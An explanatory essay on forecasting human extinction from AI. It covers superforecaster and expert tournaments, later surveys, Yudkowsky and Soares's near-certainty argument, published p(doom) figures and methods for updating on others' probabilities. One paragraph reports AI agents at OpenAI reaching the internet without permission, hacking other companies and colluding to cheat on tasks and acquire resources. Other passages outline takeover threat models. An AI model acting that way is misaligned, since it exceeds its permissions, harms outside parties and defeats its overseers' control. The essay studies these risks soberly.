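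The two sides agreed more than their risk forecasts for 2100 suggest. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a broader set of disasters over the next 1,000 years, including AI killing half of humanity, at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. As with the forecasts of nuclear proliferation, a number near zero may depend heavily on its deadline, so someone who says 0.12% may just expect the danger to come later.

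### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results. The most surprising result was that AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading math contest for high-school students. The next section describes a bet about this between two AI researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Three other questions were about scores on AI benchmarks: MATH, which consists of competition problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

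| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. The superforecasters were closer than the experts on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million tons and the experts 0.60 million. In these cases the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made their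 forecasts more accurate only for AI.

Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical tournament participant.

But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Even then, there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule.

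FRI partly attributes the rules' success to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. This limits what we can learn about extinction from the comparison. The no-change rule always gives extinction a probability of zero, and anyone able to check that forecast will find that it has been correct so far, even if the risk is high.

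FRI had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to believe. It found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the risks, including AI. Karger had expected something like this in 2024, because people who disagreed about the risks had made similar short-run forecasts. People who expect slow growth can give nearly the same number for the first few years as people who expect explosive growth. The participants' overall scores combined AI with climate, weapons and other subjects, so a relationship that exists for AI alone may not be visible in them.

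### What four surprises say about 0.38%

A group that gives 38 independent events a 2.3% chance each should expect at least one to happen 59% of the time. The Olympiad miss alone is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence. The superforecasters' low probabilities for all four AI results are stronger evidence, because the errors were all in the same direction.

How much this favors the experts depends on whether the four results were independent. If they were, we can multiply the ratios in the table, and the results favor the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. At the other extreme, a single cause might have produced all four. The chance of all four could then be as high as the chance of the least likely one, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. That favors the experts by only 3.7 to 1.

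The lower figure is probably closer to the truth. The same general improvement in language models raised scores on all four tests, so anyone who underestimated that improvement would have underestimated all four scores. Similarly, one shared error in the 2016 polls led to wrong predictions in several states.

The choice between 3.7 and 65 has only a small effect on a forecast of extinction. Suppose a reader trusted both groups equally before 2025 and averaged their forecasts to get 1.7%. Evidence of 3.7 to 1 in the experts' favor would raise their weight to 79% and the average to 2.4%. Evidence of 65 to 1 would raise the average to 3.0%. The average cannot exceed the experts' own 3%, because their better record on benchmarks only justifies giving their forecast more weight.

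Even this small shift assumes that people who are better at predicting AI's test scores are also better at predicting whether AI will kill everyone. The second question depends on much more, such as whether advanced systems will have harmful aims and whether people can stop them. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labor cheaply would arrive by 2070. The median forecast of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. If the superforecasters' only mistake was to expect slow progress, correcting it would raise their forecast more than fourfold, but only to 1%.

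The results weaken one common reason for trusting the 0.38% forecast, the superforecasters' excellent record. They earned that record mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within a year. Their record on AI now includes an event that happened after they gave it a 2.3% probability. None of the 38 answers tested the part of the forecast that depends on their view of what a very capable AI would do.

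Another AI question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favor the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favor the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

### From 2% to one in 30 million

FRI also asked several hundred members of the public about the same risks. Their median forecast for AI causing extinction by 2100 was 2%, between those of the superforecasters and the experts. FRI then showed the same people the true probabilities of eight or ten events, including very rare ones such as dying from a lightning strike, and asked again. The new median was one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

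The second answer isn't necessarily the considered one. When FRI removed the rarest events from the list in a follow-up survey, several people simply chose the lowest remaining number. They may have meant only that the risk was very low. The first answer isn't much better, since many people use small percentages just as loosely. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who wanted to be optimistic and put the chance of AI causing extinction at about 15%.

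A reference point can also improve an estimate. Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000. The true figure is about one in 50,000. But nobody can look up the frequency of AI-caused extinction, so we can't tell whether a comparison with lightning makes an estimate of it more or less accurate.

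At the time of the interview, FRI hadn't repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts. An FRI employee commenting on the announcement expected a smaller effect for them, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a far smaller effect could matter. In the tournament's main disagreement, the experts' forecast was eight times the superforecasters', so a format change that lowered only the experts' answers tenfold would eliminate the gap.

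Breaking a risk into steps or routes can affect the total too. In experiments on the "Unlikelihood Effect", people judged an outcome less likely after learning the probability of every route to it. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) reanalyzed the original data and found that much of the effect came from a small subset of people who gave extremely low answers. It also tested whether such people had misunderstood the probabilities. Someone who lists ten ways that AI could cause a disaster, each with a 1% chance, should check that their total is near 10%, not 1%.

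People can say a rare event has become less likely while acting as if it has become more likely. *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* describes a field study in which, just after a suicide bombing, people believed the risk of another had fallen but behaved more cautiously.

Small probabilities can still be informative. Political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and his coauthors found that rounding hundreds of thousands of forecasts from the Good Judgment Project made them less accurate. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision generally helped most with very small probabilities, and that the difference between 5% and 2% can matter a great deal for policy. But those forecasters had practice and feedback, which nobody has for a risk like extinction.

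Karger advises trying both groups' numbers in any decision that depends on them. If a policy is worth adopting at both 0.3% and 3%, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If it is worth adopting only at 3%, the reader should be unsure about the policy as well as the risk.

### Estimates from 2026

FRI now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The ninth survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, asked about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. This is a much broader event than extinction, so the answers can't be compared directly with 0.38% and 3%.

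The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

The table also includes the experts' forecasts without a scenario and an automated system's forecasts, both from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

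| Probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Automated forecast (AIRO) | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Superforecasters gave a higher probability than experts did to a smaller AI disaster, defined as AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62%, and the public 35%. Someone can expect serious accidents and still think that a disaster killing hundreds of millions is very unlikely.

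The automated forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, launched in September 2026, which takes the median of forecasts by four leading AI models. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). According to *AIRO*, each model chooses its own web searches and reads the sources it finds. The models may therefore find the same published estimates, including those by human experts, so a reader who has already counted the experts shouldn't count AIRO as a fully separate opinion.

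The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) bases its case for taking AIRO seriously partly on its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment disputes this in *Not So Fast*, objecting that FRI compared models that keep improving with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. Even if the models have reached parity, that is evidence of skill on ordinary short-run questions. Superforecasters had the same kind of evidence in 2022, and their skill didn't carry over to forecasting AI benchmarks.

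The models may share this weakness. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof by its AI agents that settled one.

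Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found the same pattern. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that figure by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054.

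Todd was more optimistic than most but predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. Todd partly blames a failure to think on a log scale, where going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as from 10% to 20%. The review is informal, and many of its examples are Todd's own forecasts, but they include misses as well as hits.

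When LEAP first asked superforecasters how important AI would turn out to be, their most common answer was "technology of the decade". By the eighth survey, it was "technology of the century", according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

These misses are a reason to give the rapid scenario more weight. A reader who gives it a 30% chance and the slow one 70% would combine the experts' forecasts for 2100 into 4.4%. Reversing the weights gives 7.6%. Surprises about speed alone can't raise this reader's forecast above 10%, because that is the median expert's forecast if progress is rapid. A higher forecast would require evidence that the experts are wrong about what happens after AI becomes that capable.

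So far, faster progress on tests hasn't brought equally fast changes in the rest of the world. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and they were right.

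## Eliezer Yudkowsky's near-certain forecast of human extinction

The best-known forecast of near-certain catastrophe from AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Its central claim, as quoted in Lawfare, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

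That sentence gives no probability. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a blogger's critical review of the book, defends the omission on the grounds that Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the claim is true, not that readers should be more than 90% sure of it. Even so, a flat "will die" implies that the two are nearly certain, without giving readers a number to score.

Yudkowsky went further in 2022. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) describes him as publicly claiming a virtually 100% chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, will kill everyone. Unlike the book's claim, this one is unconditional. The book's publicity says it isn't too late to change course, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) still asks for "all hands on deck".

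Soares gave a rough overall number in an October 2026 interview with the chief executive of The Atlantic, described in TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026). He put the odds that humanity has less than ten years left at better than even, according to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. That is far below near-certainty, but it doesn't contradict the book.

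### From "if anyone builds it" to "everyone will die"

The overall probability of extinction from AI depends on whether anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, as well as on what happens if they do:

P(extinction) = P(built) × P(extinction if built) + P(not built) × P(extinction from AI anyway)

The last term covers extinction caused by weaker AI or by a superintelligence that someone builds with better methods. If we set it to zero for simplicity, the overall probability is the product of two numbers.

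| Chance that someone builds it | Extinction if built: 99% | Extinction if built: 50% | Extinction if built: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94% | 47.5% | 9.5% |
| 75% | 74% | 37.5% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 25% | 5% |
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 2% |

Someone can be 99% sure of the book's claim and still put the overall risk at 20% if they think people probably won't build superintelligence. Someone else could reach 20% by thinking that people will almost certainly build it and that it has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

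An overall 99% probability of extinction requires a probability of at least 99% both that superintelligence will be built and that it would cause extinction if built. Yudkowsky's 2022 view therefore required near-certainty about politics as well as about AI, because governments or companies might stop the work in time. Evidence that superintelligence would be deadly doesn't show that nobody will stop it.

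Yudkowsky and Soares write that superintelligence could arrive in "two or five years" and that they would be surprised if it were more than 20 years away, according to BroBible's *Scientists Warn ‘Everyone, Everywhere’ Will Die Once Artificial Superintelligence Is Developed*. If "surprised" means they see a 10% chance of it taking that long, and extinction is 99% likely once somebody builds it, the overall risk is 89%. A 50% chance that governments stop the work would cut this to about 45%.

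*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests an earlier median date of early 2028 if nobody slows development. A reader who accepted both that date and the book's claim would give about a 50% chance that somebody builds a fatal system by then.

The phrase "anything remotely like current techniques" also makes the claim hard to test. If someone builds a superintelligence in 2032 and humanity survives, Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the techniques had changed too much for the claim to apply. To prevent this, they would have to say in advance which changes would make the claim no longer apply.

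### The narrow target

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that much about the future is hard to predict, but think this outcome is an exception. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes it as the one "easy call" and loss of control as the default result of building superhuman AI.

Yudkowsky set out the main steps of his argument in a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan. An intelligent system can have almost any goal, so intelligence alone won't make it kind. Most goals give it a reason to take resources that people need, even if it isn't hostile to them. It may also gain abilities so quickly that people can't stop it.

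Yudkowsky and Soares think people will survive only if the AI's goals are among the few that leave room for humans. They are nearly certain of extinction for the same reason anyone can be nearly certain that a particular lottery ticket will lose, which is that almost all the possibilities lead to that outcome. They therefore ask people who expect survival to explain how developers will give an AI one of those few goals. They doubt that developers can, because companies don't understand the software they are building. Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, reports that Yudkowsky and Soares consider the work closer to alchemy than to science.

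Critics put the burden of proof on those who predict extinction. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls extinction the extraordinary claim and objects that the book supports it with thought experiments and unexamined premises. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, also find little evidence in the book. They work at an AI company that a ban would hurt, but that doesn't make their objection wrong.

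Bayes' rule shows how much a forecast of extinction depends on which side bears the burden of proof. Suppose one reader starts with odds of 1:999 for survival, because so few of the goals an AI could have are safe, and then sees evidence for survival with a likelihood ratio of 100. The probability of survival rises to 9%, leaving a 91% chance of extinction. Another reader starts with odds of 1:999 for extinction, because no technology has ever wiped out humanity, sees equally strong evidence for extinction, and ends up with a 9% chance of extinction. Both have responded correctly to strong evidence against their starting point, but their probabilities of extinction still differ by a factor of ten.

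Neither the record of past technologies nor a count of possible AI goals gives a real base rate for extinction. No past technology was smarter than people, and if one had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to count it. Training doesn't pick an AI's goals at random. Someone throwing darts blindfolded will hit a target covering 1% of a wall about 1% of the time, but a good player will hit it much more often. Similarly, we can infer little from the share of possible goals that are safe until we know how well developers can steer training.

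The estimated risk can also depend on which outcome people break into steps. Suppose extinction requires five things to happen, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it. The risk is then 0.8^5, or 33%. If survival instead requires five such things, the risk is 67%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk by multiplying the probabilities of several steps toward catastrophe, and Soares objected that this method is biased. A reader can check for such bias by estimating both outcomes step by step and seeing whether the two probabilities add up to 100%.

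### How good is the aim?

Yudkowsky and colleagues describe how, in 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet without permission, hacked other companies, and worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. These incidents are strong evidence against the view that today's training reliably produces the intended behavior. They are much weaker evidence for a 99% risk of extinction over a 20% risk, because someone who put the risk at 20% could also have expected such failures. Developers might also learn from failures like these before anyone builds a superintelligence.

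Whether developers can learn in time depends partly on how fast AI improves. Garfinkel argues that the classic case for extinction relied on a very sudden jump in ability, and that by 2022 many researchers no longer found the idea of such a jump convincing. If progress is gradual, developers can correct their mistakes on weaker systems first. One defender of the argument replied that it makes little difference whether the jump takes a week or a year. Recent evidence has strengthened the case for a fast jump. Jurkovic writes that AI is now speeding up AI research faster than in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario considered extreme at the time.

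Humans could also lose control of AI without going extinct. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, reports that AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence could and would try to dominate the world, but disagree more about whether everyone would die. The bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz recommend the book to general readers, though they are much less certain of its main claim.

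Kaveh (2026), a physicist, argues in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that an AI would face physical obstacles, since it would have to move huge amounts of material and coordinate a worldwide attack without anyone noticing. This is an objection to reasoning about superintelligence as some people do, by analogy with a chess player who can be sure of losing to a stronger opponent without knowing which moves will do it. The objection is a good reason to doubt detailed stories that end in 2030. It has less force against the book, which sets no deadline and leaves room for an AI to spend decades building what it needs.

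Together, the replies leave a serious risk of extinction but don't support a probability of 99%. The narrow-target argument gives a good reason to worry that AIs will have unintended goals. To be nearly certain of extinction, a reader must also be nearly sure that developers can't get better at giving AIs the goals they intend, that later corrections will fail, and that an AI in control would kill everyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026), a leading mathematician, takes the argument seriously without becoming nearly certain. Gowers found the book better than expected and gave up some earlier objections, but remained far too uncertain to argue for any particular position.

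### Where other people's numbers fall

Many well-known people in AI have given their own estimates, often called "p(doom)". The figures below for Yampolskiy, Musk, Amodei, Hinton and LeCun come from Axios. Scott Alexander's comes from Pinker (2026), *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. The estimates by Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, come from a blog post by wennerberg (2026), *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*.

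| Person | Probability | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "Doom", no date |
| Nate Soares | Over 50% | Humanity doesn't have ten years left |
| Scott Alexander | 20–33% | AI causes human extinction, no date |
| Buck Shlegeris | About 20% | Within a year, misaligned AI ends normal life through death, enslavement or collateral damage |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom", no date |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome |
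| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | "Doom", no date |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |
| Ben Garfinkel (2022) | Low to mid single digits | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century |
| Yann LeCun | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom", no date |

Most of these people think the risk is large, but few are nearly certain. Yampolskiy's odds of 9,999:1 are about 10,000 times Soares's if Soares's estimate is close to 50%, and about 90,000 times Hubinger's if Hubinger's is close to 10%. Yampolskiy used to advise MIRI, so his near-certainty and Yudkowsky's may not be fully separate opinions.

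LeCun's claim is hard to convert to a probability because it depends on how likely the reader thinks nuclear holocaust is. Someone who puts nuclear holocaust at 10% might take "a lot less likely" to mean 1%, while someone who puts it at 0.1% might take it to mean one in 100,000. LeCun also said that any guess about doom is a wild one, which is a good reason to avoid probabilities near 0 or 1.

A forecast's time frame can change unnoticed when someone restates it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's 10% "within the next decade" correctly, then restates it as a 10% chance by 2030. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 4% over the four years to 2030. Shlegeris's 20% covers a single year but a much broader event, so it can't be compared directly with Hubinger's number.

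Critics also object to giving numbers at all. Gold (2026) points out in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI, although the public may assume that Hubinger's job makes 10% an expert estimate. Hinton likewise calls such numbers gut feelings. This is a good reason to treat them as rough opinions, but people who refuse to give a number still have to decide how much effort the risk deserves, and "over 10%" is more informative than "possible".

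### Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction in advance, so Garfinkel looked at Yudkowsky's earlier predictions, using examples from about 15 years of writing.

In an essay last updated in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive "no later than 2010". He considered its deliberate misuse virtually certain. He hoped superintelligence would come first, and MIRI, under an earlier name, began as an attempt to build it.

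In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his small team to develop an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The team also planned a new programming language, Flare, and promised it would solve problems no other language realistically could. Garfinkel found little sign that this work had helped AI development.

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about how advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement using a few deep insights and little computing power to write an AI that could reprogram itself. Hanson thought that computing power and accumulated knowledge mattered more. AI has since improved through huge amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's view better. But Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand that now looks like a dead end, and Garfinkel accepts that Yudkowsky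 was more reasonable on some other points.

Garfinkel's remaining examples are harder to score. By the early 2010s, Yudkowsky had put the risk of doom at around 50%, which Garfinkel considers too high for the arguments available then. Someone who finds those arguments convincing won't count the estimate as a mistake.

Garfinkel calls the examples "cherry-picked" and says a full review would give a better impression of Yudkowsky, so they are limited evidence of his overall accuracy. If someone made 40 bold forecasts and got 80% of them right, a critic could still list eight misses. The list also lacks most of what a usable record needs, because few of the forecasts came with probabilities and nobody has collected Yudkowsky's other forecasts.

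Yudkowsky's youth at the time is another reason to discount the earliest examples, and he has disowned everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel replies that the nanotechnology forecast still matters because it closely resembles the current one. Both predict that a new technology will probably kill everyone soon, and Yudkowsky held both after years of thought.

Failed predictions of extinction are also a biased test, because only survivors can check them. The nanotechnology example is less affected by this bias, because the technology itself also failed to arrive by 2010. We can therefore fairly count the prediction as wrong about timing, but we can't learn much from it about how dangerous the technology would have been.

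In the comments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that a mixed record comes with doing original work, since people who have no big misses may simply never have made big claims. He also credited Yudkowsky with being among the first to develop the case for taking AI risk seriously. Ngo thought Yudkowsky was overconfident, but that readers should correct for this and still give his views a lot of weight. In one example, Yudkowsky is 90% sure of a set of claims and other researchers give them 10%. Ngo halves Yudkowsky's figure to 45%. He then gives it 30% of the weight and the other researchers' figure 70%, which yields about 20%.

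Another researcher, Rohin Shah, replied that the exact number can make far more than a factor-of-two difference. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic helps humanity's long-term survival in only one case out of 10,000, compared with more than half of cases if the chance is below 50%. Someone dividing money between AI safety and pandemic prevention needs to take that difference into account.

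Ngo's argument is a good reason to read Yudkowsky, and Garfinkel agrees, but it doesn't justify accepting Yudkowsky's probabilities as stated. Even Ngo's sympathetic correction would cut 99.99% to about 50%, lowering the odds from 9,999:1 to 1:1. Garfinkel's examples can't show how often Yudkowsky is wrong, but they do show that he has previously made very confident predictions about the path of technology that were wrong.

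### The bet with Paul Christiano

Yudkowsky did attach a probability and a date to one forecast, about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In November 2021 he discussed the question with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who put the chance at 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded the terms of their bet and later treated Yudkowsky's number as exactly 16%.

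AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. The likelihood ratio is 16/8, or 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favor. If no AI had reached that level, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favor. Someone who had trusted them equally could now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight.

One commenter thought that even 2 to 1 was too strong, because neither man had spent long on the question. Christiano largely agreed, and added that a few hours of thought about math contests is an imperfect test of anyone's wider view of AI. Another commenter had forecast 30%, which beats Yudkowsky's 16% by almost as much as Yudkowsky's forecast beat Christiano's. The 16% also beats the tournament superforecasters' 2.3% by 7 to 1 and the AI experts' 8.6% by about 1.9 to 1.

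The bet is good evidence that Yudkowsky was less surprised than most forecasters by fast progress in AI. Christiano said in advance that losing would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, which doubles the odds. But the bet didn't test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone. It also can't show how often Yudkowsky is right when he is nearly certain, because 16% isn't an extreme probability.

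Yudkowsky and Christiano also looked for something that only Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but they found no clear disagreement that would be settled before what Christiano called "the end of days". Yudkowsky expects life to look fairly normal until shortly before the disaster, so he makes few unusual predictions that anyone could check in time.

### The record of confident skeptics

Some people are just as confident that AI will progress slowly or do no great harm, and nobody has a complete scored record for them either. The clearest results are about progress, where low forecasts have done badly. For example, Michael Vassar publicly bet against an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*), and AI reached that level before the deadline. But a list of failed skeptical forecasts is a biased sample, as is a list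 of Yudkowsky's misses. It leaves out the skeptics who correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

Yudkowsky has also underestimated AI, despite being very worried about it. He has said that he lost money betting that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, would improve more slowly than it did.

If a skeptic underestimated AI progress, that is a reason to raise the estimated chance that someone builds superintelligence, but not the chance of extinction if they do. The same is true of the tournament's superforecasters.

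People who doubt the danger itself have made few forecasts that critics can score. Pinker has doubted extinction scenarios since his 2018 book. This autumn he turned down Alexander's challenge to a public debate with money at stake, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. That is a reasonable view of debates, but a forecast with a probability and a date would avoid the problem. Kaveh's argument at least includes a date, 2030.

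Near-zero claims also need an allowance for a flawed argument. If there is a 5% chance that Kaveh is wrong about the physical obstacles, and a 10% risk of extinction in that case, the overall risk is at least 0.5%. A skeptic who puts the risk at one in 10,000 needs to be much more than 95% sure about the obstacles, or have a second argument that doesn't depend on them.

If humanity is still here in October 2036, that will favor forecasters who gave extinction by then almost no chance. It will favor them by 2 to 1 over someone who said 50%, but by only 1.1 to 1 over someone who said 10%. If governments have stopped companies from building superintelligence by then, survival will be almost no evidence about whether Yudkowsky and Soares were right about what would have happened otherwise.

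## What a 99% forecast of catastrophe should do to a reader who starts at 5%

Suppose a reader puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 5%, then learns that a well-known researcher puts it at 99%. Both numbers refer to the same event and deadline, so the two people really disagree. The reader's new probability depends on how strong the researcher's statement is as evidence. The table shows the result under several assumptions, starting from the reader's odds of 1:19.

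| How the reader treats the claim | What the claim is worth | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Defers completely | It replaces the reader's number | 99% |
| Counts it as independent evidence at face value | 99:1 | 84% |
| Discounts it to the rate for political experts' "sure things" | 5.4:1 | 22% |
| Gives it 10% of the weight in a linear pool | | 14% |
| Discounts it to the rate for quiz answers at 100:1 | 2.7:1 | 12% |
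| Gives it 10% of the weight in a log-odds pool | | 10% |
| Ignores it | 1:1 | 5% |

### Taking the number at face value

Complete deference makes sense only if the reader trusts the researcher's information and judgment, whatever the researcher concludes. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, thinks such deference is rarely reasonable. He would believe a good weather forecaster who was confident that it would snow tomorrow, but he would conclude that she was crazy if she were confident that it would rain eggplants.

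The 84% comes from a rule that Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose for learning someone else's probability. The reader multiplies the two sets of odds, so 1:19 times 99:1 gives 99:19. If the two probabilities are *p* and *q*, the result is

*pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

Multiplying the odds, unlike averaging, can give a probability more extreme than either person's. In one of their examples, a doctor is 97% sure of a dosage and a colleague who worked it out separately is 96% sure. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence to 96.5%, even though the colleague reached the same answer. Multiplying the odds raises it to 99.9%.

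Easwaran and colleagues offer the rule as a shortcut for Bayes' rule, but for a claim of 99% the two agree only if the researcher is 99 times as likely to say "99%" when the catastrophe is coming as when it isn't. The quiz volunteers fell far short of that ratio, since at odds of 100:1 they were right only 2.7 times for every time they were wrong. Using 2.7 instead of 99 moves the reader from 5% to 12%. This is only an illustration, because the quiz answers were about causes of death and nobody has measured the equivalent ratio for forecasts of AI catastrophe.

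Taking the number at face value also makes the result depend on digits that may mean little. Shendruk lists Yudkowsky's probability of doom as over 95%. A reader who starts at 5% would move to 50% if the claim were exactly 95%, to 84% if it were 99%, and to 99.8% if it were 99.99%. If the reader instead adjusts for how often the quiz answers were right, going from stated odds of 100:1 to 10,000:1 raises the result only from 12% to 26%.

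### What the speaker would have said anyway

The basic rule treats 50% as neutral, so anything higher counts as evidence for the event. Easwaran and colleagues show how to move this neutral point. In their example, a basketball fan is always too hopeful about the team, so a listener treats the fan's 60% as neutral. The reader can likewise raise the neutral point for a researcher who tends to expect the worst.

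| Neutral answer for this speaker | What "99%" is worth | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,881:1 | 99% |
| 50% | 99:1 | 84% |
| 90% | 11:1 | 37% |
| 99% | 1:1 | 5% |

A reader who assumes the researcher's neutral point is 5% ends up adopting the 99% forecast. That assumption fits a researcher who also started at 5% and then found separate evidence strong enough to justify 99%. A neutral point of 99% fits someone who would have said 99% whatever the evidence. The reader could choose between them by checking what the researcher said about earlier technologies. Someone who once expected nanotechnology to destroy the planet probably has a neutral point well above 5%.

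The reader's own model of the risk can also limit the update. Easwaran and colleagues describe a coin that is either fair or lands heads two times in three. Two people with separate evidence each give heads a 60% chance. Multiplying their odds of heads gives 69%, which is impossible because neither kind of coin lands heads that often. Easwaran and colleagues get a sensible 63% by multiplying the odds that the coin is biased, then calculating the chance of heads.

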